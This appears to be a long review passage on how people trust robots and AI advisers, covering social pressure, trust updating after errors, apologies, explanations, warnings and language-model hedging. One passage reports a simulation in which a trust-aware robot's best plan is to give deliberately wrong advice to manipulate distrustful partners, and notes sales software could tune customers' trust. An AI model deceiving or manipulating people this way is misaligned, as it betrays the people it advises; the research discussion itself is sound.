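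A person can give in to social pressure from a robot without thinking the robot is right. *Hey Siri, I'll Have What You're Having* cites earlier research in which robots put social pressure on children and influenced how healthily they ate. In *Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025), discouragement from a robot reduced risk-taking among young adults. A robot's influence can therefore be good for people even if it does not work by giving them better information.

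A robot's body might matter more for social pressure than for questions of fact, since a robot in the room is presumably harder to ignore than a line of text. To test this, researchers would have to compare a physical robot with a screen on a question people can already answer. If more people gave a wrong answer with the robot present, social pressure would be a better explanation than belief in the robot's knowledge.

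Giving a robot authority can make people trust it less. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people aged 18 to 41 interacted with a Pepper robot. They were more likely to trust it for help when it was presented as an assistant to a person in charge than when it was in charge itself. The Georgia Tech team thought people accepted the evacuation robot's authority in an emergency, but the same role may annoy people in a quiet laboratory.

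### Changing choices without changing trust

*Influencing Health Decisions using Robot Counseling, Mobility, and Gesture* (2018) varied a robot's gestures and conversation separately. When the robot pointed at healthy foods, participants made better dietary choices. When it held a conversation designed to build trust, they said they trusted it more, but this had no effect on how much it persuaded them. The experiment had only 23 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, but it illustrates why designers can't assume that a more trusted robot will be more effective.

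Pointing may work simply by drawing people's eyes to the salad. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) use "compliance" to mean a positive response to a system's request or recommendation, and treat it as more than a matter of trust. Their examples include giving a thumbprint to an airport scanner and starting a television programme that a streaming service suggests. Neither requires much thought about whether the machine is trustworthy, and a traveller who refuses the scan may not get through the airport.

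Conversation can change people's answers even when the assistant has no body. The assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiment could only talk, yet most students in one group sided with it even after it had repeatedly argued for wrong answers. It could respond to whatever a student said, whereas NAO read out plot summaries and QT followed a fixed sequence of steps and sometimes misheard replies. Most comparisons of robots and screens used older machines like these, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot that argues as well as a modern chat program.

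A body might add less to a robot that runs a language model, because the conversation would already be persuasive, or it might add more, because people would no longer lose patience with the speech. Researchers could test this by running the same language model in a chat window, through a loudspeaker and in a robot, and having each version recommend an option that is not the best. They would need to record what people chose and how much they liked and trusted each version.

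Such an experiment would still leave out one advantage of a body, the ability to reach people who were not looking for advice. Someone has to open a chat program before it can recommend anything, but a robot beside a bakery counter can speak to every customer who walks past.

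## Whether people correct their trust after seeing errors

Many of the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments gave up on a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. In the main Georgia Tech evacuation experiment, half of the volunteers watched a robot get lost, and all of them followed it through smoke a few minutes later. These are the best-known results supporting the views that people trust machines too little and too much, and they look like opposite reactions to seeing a machine make mistakes. Judging either reaction requires some idea of how much an error should matter.

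### How far trust should fall

In an invented example, a user thinks it 80% likely that an adviser is a good one, which is right 90% of the time, and 20% likely that it is a poor one, which is right half the time. The adviser then makes an error. A good adviser errs in 10% of cases and a poor one in 50%, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

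chance that the adviser is good = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 44%

One error has nearly halved her belief that the adviser is good. If the adviser then gets three answers right in a row, her belief rises to 59%, 72% and 82%, slightly above where it began. If its first answer had been right, her belief would have risen only from 80% to 88%. Errors change her belief more than successes do because she expected successes. It can therefore be rational for trust to fall sharply after one mistake and recover slowly.

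Whether she should stop following the adviser depends on how its expected accuracy compares with her own. Before the error, she could expect its next answer to have an 82% chance of being right, and afterwards 68% (0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 50%). After the same error, someone who gets 70% of such questions right alone should prefer her own answer, while someone who gets 60% right should keep following the adviser.

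The example shows that a drop in confidence is weak evidence of prejudice against machines. It does not excuse most of the forecasters, though, because they had seen both the model's errors and their own larger ones.

People seem to adjust how much they rely on an adviser to match what they expect of it. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* describes an online experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of people) with advice from an AI. A computational model of their choices indicated that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on a changing level of trust, which reflected how capable they expected it to be. But people can correct their trust only if they find out that the adviser was wrong.

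### Wrong four times in a row

Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments, including the one in which 61% sided with a deliberately wrong assistant. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

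In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never learned it.

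| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Confidence before the last conversation | Sided with an adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
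| 4: another participant | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, the share of students who sided with the always-right assistant when it disagreed with them rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. The share fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right version and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. For the always-wrong version, it then rose to 61% in the last conversation, probably because students were so unsure of that question.

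The 128 students in the second experiment got no feedback, and they were as likely to side with an assistant that had been wrong four times as with one that had been right four times.

Since different students took part at different times, something other than feedback might have caused this contrast. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion much harder by having the assistant always argue for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who had conversations with feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer when the assistant had a good record, and 21% did when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a gap that could easily be chance.

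These students used the adviser's record much as a person with calibrated trust would, but in the last conversation this misled two-thirds of those who had seen a perfect record. A good record helps predict the next answer only if the adviser keeps behaving the same way.

About half of the students in this experiment had no conversation with the assistant and saw only a line naming one answer as correct. They followed the hints less often than the students who talked with the assistant, but feedback had a similar effect on both groups. With feedback, 25% of those who saw only the line accepted the last wrong hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if the earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The assistant's arguments therefore made it more persuasive whether its earlier hints had been right or wrong, and the researchers found no reliable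 evidence that conversation increased the effect of a good record.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in such assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, 83% of participants sided with GPT-5 when it disagreed with them, while only 50% sided with a human adviser. However, the third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. Students who learned that the assistant had been right deferred to it more often (67%) than students who had an equally good assistant but no feedback (38%).

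In the second experiment, the students without feedback sided with the always-wrong assistant in 53% of the early disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%. Afterwards, they also estimated that the always-wrong one had made mistakes more often. But in the last conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

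Even students who received feedback could not tell why the always-wrong assistant kept failing. They rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as likely an explanation as someone having instructed it to mislead them (5.9). This matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may be right next time, while one instructed to mislead will presumably try again.

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults discussed questions with either GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, or another participant. In the last conversation, the share of people GPT-5 persuaded was 35 percentage points lower when its record was half right than when it was perfect. For human advisers the difference was only 6 points, which could be chance. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' proposal that people punish machines more than humans for the same mistakes. Yet GPT-5 with a half-right record persuaded slightly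 more people than humans with a perfect one. The human advisers were also amateurs who sometimes defended right answers with invented facts, so their good records may have counted for less. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Almost everyone who had GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but about half of those talking to a person also thought they had an AI.

None of these participants earned anything for being right, and each had only five short conversations in one sitting. People with more to lose might check more carefully or learn faster.

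### The faulty robot at lunch

People may notice a machine's faults, trust it less and still do what it asks. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a home robot. The 40 participants, aged 19 to 60, came to a house at the University of Hertfordshire as if to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot received them. The robot worked smoothly for one group, but for the other it carried out a choice incorrectly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

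The robot then made four odd requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, and log into the friend's account with a password it gave them. People who had the faulty robot rated it significantly less trustworthy but were about as willing to comply as the others. Almost 90% of participants followed its instructions, according to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*.

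The experiment had so few participants, and they complied so often, that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the faults. Their willingness to comply did vary detectably with whether the result of the request could be undone.

The participants' explanations make it doubtful that they were relying on the robot's judgement. Salem and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, report that 26 of the 40 described taking orders or following instructions without question. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally act that way, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they might have thrown the letters away because they thought the researcher wanted them to, even after seeing the robot drive badly.

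The robot's faults were also poor evidence of whether its requests were mistaken. A robot that turns the wrong way in a living room might still have correct instructions from its owner to clear the table. Participants could reasonably think the robot was clumsy without thinking it was wrong about the letters, although this hardly explains why people followed its request about the orange juice.

### Early and late errors

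In the invented example, the user ends at 82% whether the adviser's error comes before or after its three right answers. The order should matter only if she thinks the adviser may have changed, for instance after a software update, because its latest answers would then be more informative.

The timing of an error affects how much trust people lose, but findings differ on whether early or late errors do more damage. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a robot lost the most trust when it failed at the end of a task, and a study by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* also reports that early AI errors reduce trust more than late ones, which users generally forgive.

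In an experiment by Freel and colleagues, 364 participants played military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, on the first image, the last image or one in between. A control group saw no mistake. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The researchers found that both the timing and the severity of the error affected trust, and that the order of results could matter especially when less was at stake. They warn that a designer could arrange results to "end on a high note" and make a system seem better than it is.

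A single trust rating at the end of a study can't show whether people would have acted differently. In a study described in a 2025 student conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the weight they gave its advice did not differ reliably. Most participants may never have noticed the errors, according to the abstract. That would make the difference in ratings hard to explain.

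### Winning trust back

People can regain trust in a machine when it works properly again. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology. A success raised perceived reliability as much right after a failure as it did with no failure before it. Bets are a better measure than ratings because people lose money if they judge wrongly, though a coin toss is a low standard to compare the robot with.

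Trust can recover more slowly when the adviser is a chatbot. In a trivia experiment by PNNL (2025), an American national laboratory, people rated their trust in a language model and the reliability of each answer. Trust fell immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than perceived reliability. Some participants said they still distrusted the model even after its later answers were accurate. Pareek and colleagues (2024) write that higher accuracy often fails to restore trust fully, and can only help if users can detect it. For example, a patient who can't judge a diagnosis won't notice that a diagnostic program has improved.

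Trust can also return when it shouldn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helps with bathing fell when it first made errors, then rose almost to their starting level while the errors continued. People may have decided that the errors were minor, which would be reasonable, or they may have grown used to them.

Many robot designers try to repair trust by having the robot apologise, explain itself or look sorry. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tried this with 30 students at Virginia Tech and a four-legged robot with an arm and a screen. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it counted the bricks in storage and reported the number. In each task, the robot succeeded once and displayed a glad face. It then failed, displayed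 a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

Students rated their trust at each step with the 14-item version of Schaefer's questionnaire. Their trust averaged 65.3 out of 100 before they worked with the robot.

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

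After the apology, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task ((65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 0.44) and 38% in the counting task. Ratings of the robot as friendly and communicative recovered most. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is sensible, because an apology gives little information about whether the robot will bring the right brick next time.

The apology may not have caused the recovery. Every student received it, so nobody knows how far trust would have risen if the robot had stayed silent. Some of the rise might have come from the short time that had passed since the failure, or from students guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology in the fetching task. Several such students said that on a noisy building site they would prefer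 immediate action to an apology.

After one failure, 90% of the students said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After a second failure, 63% said they would. Most were therefore more patient than their ratings suggest, though they risked little by agreeing to try a robot again in a laboratory.

Other experiments have compared ways for a robot to repair trust after an error. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies in which the robot accepts blame can repair trust better than denials, and that denying a fault is sometimes worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors worked best. The results may differ because the excuses were not equally believable, since someone who believes that a blocked corridor caused a failure has less reason to expect another failure.

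Apologies and other verbal repairs also work less well when a robot keeps failing. *When Robots Say No* reports that Esterwood and Robert tested repair after repeated violations and found that no strategy brought trust back to its original level. *WSM-Aware HRI* notes that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than when it has tried a simpler form of repair. PNNL's researchers tried three strategies for limiting the damage in their trivia experiment and found no difference between them. Arguably, trust should not recover fully, because an apology that fully restored trust in a machine that kept failing would produce blind trust.

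### Why forecasters leave and evacuees follow

Feedback has the best experimental support of the possible explanations for the conflict between the two founding results. Jones and colleagues gave feedback to people at random and found that only those who received it adjusted to an assistant's record. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) also found that the outcome of advice was the main influence on trust in an expert who worked with an AI assistant. But feedback alone can't explain the conflict, because both groups had it. The forecasters learned of the model's errors, and the evacuees saw the robot go into the wrong room.

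One popular explanation, pressure, rests on a comparison between studies, because none of the experiments described here varied both an earlier error and the pressure to decide. The evacuees faced an alarm and smoke, while the forecasters could take their time. Salem and colleagues' participants don't fit this pattern, since they were under no threat and still complied with a robot they had seen fail.

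A better explanation is that people stop following an adviser after an error if they have something else to follow. Nayyar and Wagner's simulated evacuation supports this directly, because they varied both the robot's earlier performance and a crowd's behaviour. An earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 33 percentage points when a crowd was running the other way, and by 15 points when nobody else was around.

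People can also rely on their own answer instead of the advice. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. The always-wrong assistant with feedback persuaded 61% of students when they were unsure and 21% when they were nearly certain. However, these figures come from two different experiments, and the researchers selected questions by confidence instead of changing how confident people were. The forecasters could use their own forecasts, which they often overrated. The evacuees had a marked exit, but may have assumed that an emergency robot knew of a better one.

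People may also ignore an error if they think it belongs to a different task. The forecasters saw the model fail at the same job they were about to choose it for. The evacuees saw the robot fail to find a conference room, not an exit, and they questioned it only when it erred during the emergency itself. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot that had previously failed at a related or an unrelated task. The results suggested more trust after an unrelated failure, but there were only nine participants, so this explanation still depends mostly on comparisons between studies. It also can't explain every result, since a detour in Nayyar and Wagner's simulation made people less willing to follow the robot later.

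The two founding experiments also differed in how firmly participants had to commit. A forecaster who chose the model had to accept its next ten forecasts unseen, while an evacuee could turn back at any step. Later work by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that this difference matters, since people who could adjust a model's forecasts did not lose confidence in it when they learned of its errors. Being able to overrule a machine may therefore help people keep trusting it after it makes mistakes, whether or not they are good at spotting the next one.

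## Whether explanations, warnings and stated confidence help people tell good advice from bad

People who can overrule an automated adviser still have to recognise when it is wrong. Designers try to help them by having the adviser explain its recommendations, display a warning or state how sure it is. Researchers often test these additions by counting how many people follow the advice with and without them. If fewer people follow it, the count alone can't show whether they have started to reject mainly the bad advice or have become warier of all advice, which does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

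### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each recommendation seems right to a person to some degree. Correct recommendations seem more right on average, but impressions vary, so the impressions of correct and incorrect advice form two overlapping bell curves. The person accepts a recommendation when it seems right enough to pass some threshold.

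Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Someone with a *d*′ of 0 cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. Bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for people who accept advice readily and positive for people who are reluctant to. If *H* is the share of right recommendations a person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones, then

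*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(30%) is −0.52.

The invented person who answered 100 questions disagreed with her adviser on 30 of them. Of the adviser's recommendations in those cases, she accepted 18 of the 20 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8 and a *c* of about −0.4. The table shows how two different warnings might change her score. It also includes the person who accepted 70% of advice regardless of its quality.

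| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d*′ | *c* | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 | 85 |
| Warning makes her warier of all advice | 82% | 18% | 1.8 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| Warning helps her recognise wrong advice | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0.0 | 87 |
| Person who accepts 70% of all advice | 70% | 70% | 0.0 | −0.5 | 77 |

Both warnings reduce over-reliance, so both would look successful in a study that measured only that. But the warning that makes her warier of everything leads her to follow about one fewer wrong recommendation and nearly two fewer right ones, so her score falls slightly.

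### Warnings about X-rays

*Using Agent Features to Influence User Trust, Decision Making and Task Outcome* (2023) tested two such additions in an online experiment by the group that ran the restaurant experiments. The analysis covered 118 lay people who looked for signs of viral pneumonia in chest X-rays. They saw each image for four seconds and answered yes or no. A picture of a Pepper robot then appeared with a message, followed by the robot's recommendation, and they answered again.

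The study used 20 X-rays, half of them easy and half so hard that an earlier group had done no better than chance on them. Each X-ray appeared three times, with a different message each time, for a total of 60 trials. One message stated only that the robot had a recommendation. Another was a disclaimer that some qualities of the image might affect the system. The third was a request for more information, which participants answered by ticking features they had noticed, such as white spots or clouding. Their replies had no effect on the recommendation. The robot was right 60% of the time with every message, but participants never learned this or whether their own answers were right.

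People switched to the robot's answer in 26% of trials with the plain announcement, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% when the robot asked for more information. Both additions reduced reliance slightly, and their effects did not differ reliably. People switched slightly more often on hard images (26%) than on easy ones (23%).

These percentages understate how readily people switched, because they count all trials and people could switch only when the robot disagreed with them. If their errors were independent of the robot's and they were right at least half the time, they disagreed with it in 40–50% of trials. Switching in 26% of all trials would then mean switching in half to two-thirds of disagreements.

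The robot was right just as often with the disclaimer as without it, so the disclaimer gave people no information about which recommendations to reject. It could have improved their choices only by making them think harder in general, and the same is true of the request for information. That request reduced reliance, whereas asking diners about their preferences had raised their trust in a restaurant recommender. The difference may be that diners know best what they like, while a medical program that asks a lay person to describe an X-ray can seem unable to read it.

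### Choosing when to show a warning

If warnings lower reliance, software could show them only to people who rely on it too much. *Using Trust to Determine User Decision Making & Task Outcome* (2021) reported an experiment in which trust measured from people's behaviour at the start could predict how well they did on a task with a machine's help. *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration* (Herse, Vitale and Williams, 2023) builds on this work with the design of a system that estimates a user's trust and chooses messages based on that estimate.

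Their system uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when something important can't be observed directly. Here that is the user's trust, which can be low, moderate or high. The software tracks the probability of each level and shows the same kind of message throughout each round of 20 X-rays.

Ten of the X-rays in each round have known diagnoses. From the user's answers to these, the software calculates *c*, which it treats as a sign of trust, and updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose that it starts with all three levels equally likely, and the user then accepts almost everything. If people do this 10% of the time when their trust is low, 30% when it is moderate and 60% when it is high, the new probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. (The full calculation also allows for trust changing between rounds.)

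The software then calculates which message should bring the highest reward in the next round. The reward depends on how much the user's accuracy has changed since the previous round, so the system is built to improve diagnoses and will lower trust if that helps.

Herse and colleagues tested the system on simulated people, each modelled on one of the 118 participants. Each simulated person had a separate *d*′ and *c* for every combination of message and difficulty, estimated from that participant's answers. After 100 rounds, their average accuracy on X-rays without known diagnoses was 63% with the adaptive system, 58% with no added messages and 55% with messages chosen at random.

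The poor result for random messages suggests that the disclaimer and the request for information did not, on average, help the real participants tell good advice from bad. The adaptive system's advantage is also modest, since a simulated person who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 60%, only three points less.

A simulation cannot show how real people would react to the system. The simulated people never got tired or changed how they responded to a message, whereas a radiographer who has seen the same disclaimer fifty times may stop reading it. Some of the advantage may also come from chance. Each simulated person's *d*′ and *c* for a given message and difficulty came from only ten real decisions, so these values would vary between messages even if the messages had no effect. Software that picked the messages with the best values would then appear to help. The system also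 needs a steady supply of cases with known answers, which a hospital might have but a restaurant recommender would not.

Software that plans around a user's trust can also produce tactics its designers would not want. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a mission in which a robot scans buildings for threats and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear. In one version, a person with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. When trust is low, the plan with the highest reward is therefore for the robot to give the wrong recommendation so that the person will do the right thing.

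Guo and colleagues removed this tactic by adding a reward for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on, and the team performed almost as well. They had no human participants, and the evidence they cite for such contrary behaviour concerns people dealing with other people. Still, the result shows that the software's behaviour depends heavily on its reward. If a shop used the same method with sales as the reward, the software could adjust customers' trust to whatever level sold most.

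### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

In experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, according to Mishra, Holstein and colleagues in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). This gives little support to the idea that seeing the reasons for a recommendation helps people reject it when the reasons are bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people did better with an AI's help, but explanations brought no further improvement.

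Mishra and colleagues found much the same with a recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professionals. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the model. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Half of the participants saw a short explanation with each piece of advice.

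Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, though that rise could be due to chance. These figures give a *d*′ of about 0.3 in both groups, so people could hardly tell right advice from wrong with or without an explanation. Participants saw the advice from the start and gave no answer of their own first, so the figures for wrong advice include some people who would have made the same mistake alone.

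The experiment also tested another kind of openness. GPT-5.1 had judged each price once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers had arranged for the combined verdict to be right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right.

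Participants treated agreement between the model's separate verdicts, one based on photographs and one on technical details, as evidence that its advice was right. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Participants may have thought the two verdicts were independent, although both came from the same model and could contain the same mistakes.

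Making all advice more persuasive can still improve decisions if the adviser is good. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them made participants 3.8 percentage points more accurate, because three-quarters of the advice was right. If only half had been right and people had reacted the same way, they would have become about 1.7 points less accurate (0.5 × 9.2 − 0.5 × 12.5). Participants would have done best by always following GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. The four groups were right between 62% and 67% of the time, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right.

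Explanations may fail to expose errors because a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If both arguments sound equally good, explanations make good and bad advice more convincing without making them easier to tell apart. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which even empty explanations increased trust.

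Explanations can also distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice large errors. For example, a car buyer reading an explanation about mileage may overlook rust in the photograph.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. If a robot recommends a restaurant because it is open on Mondays and serves vegan food, a diner can check this at the door, but she can't check a claim that "people like you enjoyed it". The explanations in the car experiment mostly described how GPT-5.1 had interpreted photographs and technical details that participants could already see, and gave them no new way to find out what the car was worth.

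*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested an explanation that made checking possible. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who can see the target pattern but not the pieces tells an AI which piece to place. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, often picked a wrong piece that looked similar and then repeated the person's vague description back. In the recordings used for the experiment, it chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

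The 210 participants took the place of the person giving instructions. For each move, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain it, or give the AI a clearer instruction. One group read the AI's original messages. Another also read a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, which they could compare with the instruction. Two more groups read these descriptions with uncertainty expressed in some of them, and the last group read the original messages but could see the board.

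| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Message and precise description | 79% | 57% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Description, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Description, with doubt added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

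The values of *d*′ and *c* are approximate because they are calculated from the groups' average acceptance rates. With the original messages, people accepted nearly four-fifths of the moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The descriptions reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones. They did not make the AI sound less confident, so people must have rejected moves because of what they read about the pieces.

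Participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. In a live game, they might have checked less to save time, or more because they wanted to finish the puzzle. Comparing "pink spiral" with "blue spiral" is also easy. A description of a shadow on a scan would help a patient far less than a radiographer, because the patient would not know what to compare it with.

Other work suggests more ways explanations can help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable, and reports that highlighting the relevant words in a question makes answers easier to assess. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, explanations that show how the model's reasoning differs from a person's own can help people decide better when to hand over a task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues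 in which people who understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses made better decisions with it, even though the AI was no more accurate.

Findings on contradictory explanations conflict. *AI Knows Best?* reports that people are more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations disagree, but participants in the car experiment ignored disagreement between the verdicts. They may not have known what to do about it, because nobody had told them what it meant and each written explanation supported only its own verdict.

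People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. In the fact-checking experiment where distrustful people used the underlying evidence more, those who trusted the AI more used its explanations somewhat more, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). This is only a correlation, so reading explanations may make people more trusting, or trusting people may be content with an explanation.

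### Stating how sure the adviser is

Stated confidence can help people decide which recommendations to check, but only if it differs between right and wrong ones. Suppose the adviser in the 100-question example gave every answer a confidence of 80%. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its answers are right, but people couldn't use its stated confidence to pick out the 20 wrong ones.

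Good confidence figures may not help either if the same cases are difficult for both the person and the adviser. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw an AI's confidence in each recommendation. They became more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. The AI's confidence was low mostly on cases that the people also found hard, so they had no better answer of their own. A confidence display is more useful when the person has knowledge that the AI lacks.

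In 2022 Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were correct, but that its observed accuracy had a stronger effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted the answers.

Advisers that communicate in words usually express doubt by hedging, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that such phrases made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them. The puzzle experiment shows that this reduction can fall mainly on bad advice if only bad advice is hedged. In one group, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People in that group accepted 36% of the wrong moves, close to the 30% accepted by people who could see the board.

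A real adviser couldn't hedge like this without knowing which of its answers were wrong, so Poelitz and colleagues tried a hedge that a real system could produce. They asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answers were spread over many pieces. The AI sounded about as unsure to people as it had with the perfectly placed hedges, but they now accepted 50% of the wrong moves and only 60% of the right ones.

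Hedged moves were wrong only slightly more often than moves overall (69% compared with 64%). When a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People who saw hedges on some moves accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% among people who saw no hedges at all. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is plausible, because people who know that an adviser sometimes hedges may assume that its unhedged advice is sound.

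### How language models express doubt

The language models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They hedged even fewer of their right answers (11.1%), so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones.

These rates imply that about 440 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. A reader who checked only the 170 or so hedged answers would find about 110 errors and miss the other 330. Hedges are therefore a reasonable guide to which answers to check first, but the lack of a hedge is little reason to accept an answer unchecked.

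When a question leaves out necessary information, models also tend to answer it without pointing out the omission. *Wrong with Confidence* included such questions, and the models' attempts to answer them were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 5.7% of these attempts first mentioned an assumption or the missing context. A traveller who asks when the museum opens, without naming the museum, may get a confident answer about a different one.

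Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions with three OpenAI models and found that newer models do not always ask for clarification more often. Working from images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the later GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. All three expressed more uncertainty when instructions were vague. But when the researchers filled the board with similar-looking pieces, the models made far more errors and their stated uncertainty hardly rose. They typically chose one wrong piece with almost as much confidence as they would have had in the right one.

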